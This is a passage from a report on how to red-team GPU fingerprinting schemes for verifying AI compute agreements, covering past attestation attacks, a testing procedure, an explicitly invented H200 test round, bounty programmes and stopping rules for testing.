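Software-based attestation shows what happens without agreed rules. *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (Castelluccia and colleagues, 2009) presents two attacks meant to work in general on schemes that check small wireless sensors. In one, the malicious program leaves the memory that the checksum covers, hides elsewhere on the sensor, and later restores itself by chaining together fragments of the sensor's own code. The other compresses the legitimate software to make room for malicious code and decompresses it whenever the checksum needs to read it. The paper also presents specific attacks on one such scheme, SWATT, and on a related family called ICE. Castelluccia and colleagues ran their attacks on ordinary commercial sensors.

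Adrian Perrig and Leendert van Doorn, two of SWATT's designers, published a refutation in 2010. They argued that the attacks violated the schemes' security assumptions. The compression attack was easy to settle, since Castelluccia and colleagues had admitted that it detectably changes the timing. The hiding attack is harder to judge because the answer depends on exactly what the designers had specified. It works if the checksum covers only the program memory and fails if the verifier also makes the sensor account for its data memory.

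Armknecht, Sadeghi and colleagues (2013) later wrote that the goals and assumptions of these schemes had been "only vaguely discussed", which limited confidence in their security. Writing down the goals and assumptions can expose problems before anyone builds an attack. In *Practical Analysis Framework for Software-based Attestation Scheme*, Li, Hu and colleagues applied formal criteria to SWATT and two later schemes, SCUBA and VIPER, and found four potential vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.

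A test of a GPU fingerprint could easily end in the same argument. If a tester forged a response with a second H200, the designer could reply that the scheme assumes the prover has no spare H200 at the site. If a tester overclocked the chip, the designer could reply that the clock speed was supposed to be fixed. Both replies would be fair if the designer had stated these assumptions beforehand, and a regulator could then decide whether a scheme that depends on them is useful against smugglers.

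### The order of a round

A round could go like this:

1. The designer writes down the claim and the acceptance rule. The rule gives the distance limit θ, the deadline, the number of seeds per check and the treatment of missing replies. The claim states what success rate would refute it.
2. The organiser sets the testers' limits: which documents they may read, how many chips they get, and how much time and money they can spend.
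3. The designer freezes the code, the driver version and the permitted clock settings until the round is over.
4. The testers practise on their own GPUs, then get the target chips for a fixed period.
5. A third party scores the attacks on seeds that neither the designer nor the testers have seen.
6. The designer studies the successful attacks and repairs the function.
7. The testers rerun every earlier attack against the repaired version, and a new round begins.

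The third party has to enrol the target chips before the testers receive them, on machines that neither side controls. Otherwise, the testers could copy the seeds as they reach the GPU. Enrolment takes about 19 minutes per chip with 50 seeds and eight runs of each.

Scoring needs two set-ups, because a smuggler may or may not have a live link to the chip. In one, the scorer takes the target chip away, and the testers have to answer with whatever they have built. In the other, the chip stays connected through a cable, and the scorer adds a delay to match the distance. For a chip in Guangzhou that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, the round-trip delay would be 25.5 milliseconds. The testers can then try a combined attack, in which a decoy starts on the answer while the real chip is still working, without shipping a GPU abroad.

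The scorer should also mix in genuine responses and responses from other, unmodified H200s, and pass everything to the verifier's software under code numbers. The share of genuine responses that the software rejects is the false rejection rate at the same limit.

For each attack, the record should contain the forgery rate at several response times, the number of responses the testers collected from the target, the cost, and the knowledge they used, including any documents. From the number of responses, the verifier can estimate how long a smuggler would need the chip. Collecting 300 responses takes less than 15 minutes, and collecting 30,000 takes a day. The documents should be listed in case one of them later leaks. If an attack only worked with Nvidia's description of the L2 cache, it may be harmless until that description appears online, and the organiser would want to know about it then.

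The record should also include failed attacks, with their distances and run times, so that the next team can tell which ones nearly worked and which are not worth pursuing.

Testers will usually try many variants of an attack and keep the best. They should choose it using practice seeds and submit it once. If they can submit 20 variants on the same scoring seeds, the best score will be partly luck, so the scorer has to confirm it on new seeds.

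### A hypothetical round for the H200

Everything in this example is invented, including the results. The distances use the same scale as before, where a typical genuine response lies 100 from the chip's record and another GPU's response lies 500 from it. The run time is 2.9 seconds and this time very steady, with a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds.

The designer claims that nobody can pass more than 10% of single seeds unless the enrolled chip is within 500 km of the verifier's server. The limit θ is 150, which rejects one genuine response in 50, and the deadline is 5 milliseconds after the average run time. In a check with 50 seeds, of which three may fail, even a forger who passes 80% of single seeds gets through only about 0.6% of the time. The designer still sets the threshold at 10% to leave room for attacks to improve, as they tend to once somebody has shown that they work at all.

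Four testers get three months and eight H200s of their own, and they may use only public documents. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU per hour, the GPUs cost about $52,000. The scorer uses 50 seeds for each of six target chips, or 300 in total. The table shows the share of seeds accepted at each reply deadline, after subtracting the normal network delay.

| Attempt | By 2.905 s (deadline) | By 2.93 s | By 60 s |
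| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target chip at the right place (control) | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Target chip in Guangzhou, official program | 0% | 97% | 98% |
| Target chip in Guangzhou, warm-up done in advance | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Event model with one travel time per SM | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Event model with a delay for every pair of SMs | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| Second H200 with adjusted waits | 61% | 61% | 61% |

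The claim fails twice. An attacker who prepares the warm-up in advance can hide the whole distance to Guangzhou. The fix suggested earlier is to send the seed only when the GPU is warm. This doesn't change the fingerprint, so the verifier can keep its enrolment records.

The simple event model fails, with nine of its 300 forgeries accepted. The more detailed model takes 40 seconds per answer and misses every deadline, but it would refute the claim if it were 14 times faster. Without the last column, the report would list the detailed model as a complete failure, and the next team might not try to speed it up.

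The second H200 is the most serious problem. A 50-seed check would still catch this decoy almost every time, but with somewhat better measurements of the target, it might pass more often. Suppose the error log shows that the second H200 gets nearly everything right in rounds where the SMs arrive well apart, and makes most of its mistakes in rounds where many arrive together. This suggests that the queue in front of the counter differs between chips in ways the adjusted waits do not copy. The designer therefore shortens the random waits so that more SMs arrive together.

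The drawback of the repair is that crowded rounds are less repeatable. A typical genuine response now lies at 130 from its record instead of 100, so the designer has to raise θ to 200 to keep rejecting only one genuine response in 50. The testers measure the targets again and readjust the second H200, but they pass on only 6% of seeds. The repaired function withstands all the attacks of the first round.

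In the second round of testing, a new team tries an attack the first team had not, running the end of the race on another H200. Under the old distance limit of 150, the prover could hand over 12.5% of the race's rounds before the combined list reached the limit. Under the new limit of 200, it can hand over 19%. The original function had this weakness too, but the repair has made it worse. The designer now has to check each segment of the fingerprint separately, and the testers have to repeat the whole list of attacks.

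Changing the waits also means enrolling every chip again, and once the chips are sold, an inspector would have to visit each one. Software can be patched after release, but most repairs to a fingerprinting function have to come before the first large enrolment, so the red team has to start well before then.

### Many testers or a few specialists

In 2020 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a crowdsourced test of experimental processors with built-in defences against common software attacks. The programme, called Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT), offered rewards for flaws. Over about three months, more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours attacking the processors remotely and found ten valid flaws, seven of them critical. According to DARPA, most of the critical flaws came from the way the hardware, firmware and operating system interacted. The developers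 fixed four of the ten flaws during the programme, and the researchers checked the fixes.

A GPU fingerprint would suit this format well, since anyone can rent an H200 and download the function. A crowd would also be good at attacking the weak points around the race, such as the warm-up, the retry rules and the host machine, which resemble the interactions that caused trouble in FETT. But 13,000 hours divided among 580 people is about 22 hours each, which is probably too little to learn how an L2 cache handles atomic additions. For the modelling and emulation attacks, an organiser would do better to pay a few specialists for several months.

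The way testers are paid also affects what they report. A bounty pays only for success, so testers have no reason to write up careful attempts that failed, though the verifier needs those records too. A consultant on a flat fee may prefer not to annoy the client by reporting that the product is broken. The organiser could pay a fee for complete records and a bonus for each successful forgery, using money from someone other than the designer.

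Roger Johnston's work on tamper-indicating seals is a good argument for using outsiders. These seals are meant to show whether someone has opened a container, not to keep people out. Johnston led a vulnerability assessment team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and in 1997 he and Anthony Garcia reported that they could defeat all 94 seals they studied, many of them in use for important purposes, with quick, cheap, low-tech methods. A seal's price was a poor guide to its security, and they thought small changes to the seals or their instructions would greatly improve many of them.

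A seal is a lot like a fingerprint check. To defeat it, an attacker has to open it and leave something behind that the inspector accepts, so the result depends on how closely the inspector looks. An assessment that doesn't specify how closely has the same problem as a forgery rate without a θ. The finding about instructions probably applies to fingerprint checks too. Sending a new seed for every retry takes the verifier very little effort, and it stops an attack that no improvement to the race itself would stop.

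Johnston also objects to treating a vulnerability assessment as an exam that a product can pass. In his view, every security device has an unlimited number of vulnerabilities, most of which nobody will ever find, and the purpose of looking for them is to improve the device. A regulator still has to decide whether to use the scheme, so it needs some pass mark. But it can ask the testers to suggest repairs as well as give a verdict, and it should be suspicious of a first report that finds nothing.

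### What proposals for verifying AI plan to test

Recent proposals for verifying AI agreements often mention red-teaming but describe little of it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most explicit about the order of work. It describes a system that records what enters and leaves an AI data centre and later checks random samples. Cankaya wants experts to attack the design "on the drawing board" before anyone attacks it in a laboratory, and the draft includes numbered questions for them on topics such as the threat model. From the first prototype onwards, a red team would try to run undeclared work on the monitored hardware and get the results out.

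In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify one component of such a system. The "fingerprints" here are hashes of network traffic and do not identify chips. They say the set-up still needs empirical validation and call for advanced red-teaming by specialists in cybersecurity and physical security. A demonstration could be as small as one AI server, the monitoring device and one verification server. Neither document specifies how to score the attacks or when testing would be finished.

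Starting with a review on paper makes sense for a GPU fingerprint too. Anyone can spot the warm-up shortcut and the reused seed in the paired runs by reading Tee and Happel's paper. Fixing such problems first means the laboratory team doesn't have to use GPU time on them.

Cankaya also argues that a cheating state can rehearse an attack in secret on a replica and will use it only once it is reliable. A red team should do the same. For fingerprints, the replica is another H200. A smuggler can enrol it at home, build a forgery and measure the forgery rate with the published acceptance rule, so the first forged response the verifier receives may come from an attack that has already worked thousands of times.

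A failed check may be caused by fraud, a hardware fault or a mistake in the verifier's software, and the result alone doesn't show which, so a cheating prover can blame the hardware. Cankaya therefore wants tests that identify the typical false alarms and their causes, and an agreed procedure for investigating them. In a fingerprint test, the testers should be free to report a fault instead of answering a difficult seed, since a smuggler would do the same. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate from Meta's published training data that a GPU has one unexpected hardware failure in about 50,000 hours of use, or nearly six years. An owner whose chip fails during a check every month is therefore either very unlucky or lying. Network trouble is a better excuse, because it is far more common and the verifier can't easily trace it to the owner.

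The draft's system relies on guards, cameras and inspections, with PUFs as at most an additional layer. So even if its red team found nothing, that would be little evidence that a fingerprint would be enough on its own in an unguarded data centre.

There is no known red-team result for a GPU fingerprint. The closest is TEE.fail, an attack on the keys that fingerprints are meant to replace, published in October 2025 by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, they recorded the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, extracted the processor's attestation keys, and used them to undermine Nvidia's Confidential Computing. They did not extract a key from the GPU. Intel and AMD treat physical attacks of this kind as out of scope, so this is another case where people can agree on what the attackers did but disagree on whether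 the product failed.

### Testing between rivals

If a state uses the scheme to police another state's chips, both have to believe the test results. Arms-control researchers have faced the same problem with the equipment that inspectors use on nuclear warheads. The inspected country worries that the equipment will reveal its warhead designs, and the inspectors worry that it has been rigged to give a passing result. Cankaya mentions two American examples of such equipment, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET analyses radiation measurements with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can examine, and shows the inspectors only whether the object passed. TRIS is similar but uses custom hardware that analyses a compressed radiation spectrum.

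The United Kingdom and Norway began developing equipment of this type together in 2007, so that each could study the design as it took shape. A common safeguard in this field is to build many identical units and let the inspectors pick some at random to use and others to take home and dismantle. Random selection would also stop Nvidia, or a state, from handing the testers a few chips that happen to be hard to forge. The sample still has to be large enough to be likely to include chips that are easy to forge. If 5% of H200s were easy to forge, a random sample of 24 would contain none of them 29% of the time.

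Joint testing has a discouraging record. By Cankaya's account, researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both sides trust for nuclear verification, and have failed with anything more complex than very minimal custom chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. An H200 is far more complex than any of this equipment. However, fingerprinting requires less, because the verifier does not need to trust the GPU, only to be sure that nothing else can imitate it.

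A state that verifies a rival's chips has a reason to report any forgery it finds, but if its own chips are also being verified, it has a reason to hide the forgery too. If both states use the same function, a state that helps repair it gives up an advantage and shows the other side what to look for. Each state could instead keep its own functions and test them privately. It would then have a strong reason to attack them hard and fix any weaknesses, since it would be the victim of any forgery. But the other side could not check how well the state had tested and repaired its functions, and honest owners would have no independent evidence about false alarms.

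Joint testing works better for the parts that both sides have to accept, such as the false rejection rate and the procedure after a failed check. A state could also show that it has an attack, without revealing how it works, by answering new seeds for a chip it no longer has. That would be enough for the two sides to suspend the function.

### When to stop

If an attack fails on all of n independent attempts, its true success rate p is, with 95% confidence, at most

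p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 attempts, this gives 0.99%. Cankaya applies the same math to random audits and gets 0.30% for 1,000 clean checks and 0.10% for 3,000.

But 300 seeds on six chips are not 300 independent attempts. If some H200s are easy to forge and others are not, the sample size is six, and up to 39% of all H200s could still be vulnerable. Testing 59 chips would lower this bound to 5%.

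There is little point in repeating a single attack many more times just to lower the upper limit on its success rate. After 30 failures, that limit is already about 9.5%, and a decoy that passes fewer than one check in ten would not get through two weeks of daily checks. The formula also doesn't cover attacks that nobody has tried, so an organiser with money left should usually spend it on new attacks.

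The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget. The result can then be reported without overstatement, for example as "four people with public documents did not break the function in three months." But the budget should bear some relation to what an attacker would spend. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case would be worth $72 million, and a smuggler could reasonably invest several million dollars in a forgery that works for all of them.

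Another rule is to stop after a period with no new successful attack. This looks risky, since Becker's attack on the XOR arbiter PUF came eight years after the design. A year without a new successful attack may only mean that the people who could break the function are working on other problems.

Two teams working separately can give a rough idea of how much remains to be found. Suppose one finds six weaknesses and the other five, and three are the same. If all weaknesses were equally easy to find, the estimated total would be

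6 × 5 / 3 = 10

The teams have found eight flaws between them, so about two would remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. For security flaws the estimate is usually too low, because two teams with similar training find the same easy flaws and overlook the same difficult ones. It is most useful as a warning. If the teams' lists hardly overlap, many more flaws probably remain, and it is too early to stop testing.

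With a standing bounty, the verifier doesn't have to choose a date and can keep the bounty open for as long as the function is in use. An unclaimed bounty of $1 million is some evidence that no cheap attack is widely known. It's weaker evidence that smugglers don't have one, because they could offer more for the same attack and would not ask the finder to publish it.

The designer also needs a rule for when to abandon a function, because there is always another repair to try. A reasonable rule would be to abandon it if θ has to rise so far that another H200's response passes, or if enrolment takes longer than the manufacturer will accept.

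A workable combination would be to require two rounds in a row without a successful attack, each by a new team that has the previous teams' notes, and then to approve the function for a limited period with the bounty still open. The number two is arbitrary, and nobody has enough experience with GPU fingerprints to say whether it is too few. But it is important that each team be new, because a team that has spent three months on travel times will probably start the next round with them too.

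### New drivers and new chips

An approval applies only to the configuration that the testers attacked. When Nvidia releases a new driver, the verifier must first check whether honest chips still match their records. Running 100 seeds on each of 24 enrolled H200s takes less than two GPU-hours, so this is worth doing for every release. If the fingerprints have shifted, the verifier could ask owners to load the old driver for each check, but owners would dislike that.

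Tee and Happel suggest either modelling how fingerprints change with conditions and correcting for it, or recording fingerprints under a range of conditions at enrolment. Recording under four conditions would raise the enrolment time from 11.8 to about 47 hours per GPU, and would not cover drivers released after enrolment. Correcting for the change takes less time, but a correction that works for every H200 also lets a forger update old recordings and models. If each chip needs its own correction, the verifier has to measure it on a machine that the prover controls.

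A forgery fitted under the old driver may fail under the new one only because all the delays have moved by a few cycles. If the testers reused a saved file of 132 travel times, almost any driver update would look like a security improvement, even though a smuggler would just measure the chip again. The testers should therefore keep the programs that measure the chip and build the forgery, and rerun them from the beginning after each update.

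A new generation of chips needs the full procedure, because the number of SMs, the network and the cache all change. The old attack programs are still the best place to start, and the new team should spend most of the first week on them. If the team finds a new attack, it should also try it on the H200, since those chips may stay in use for years after the testers move on to newer ones.
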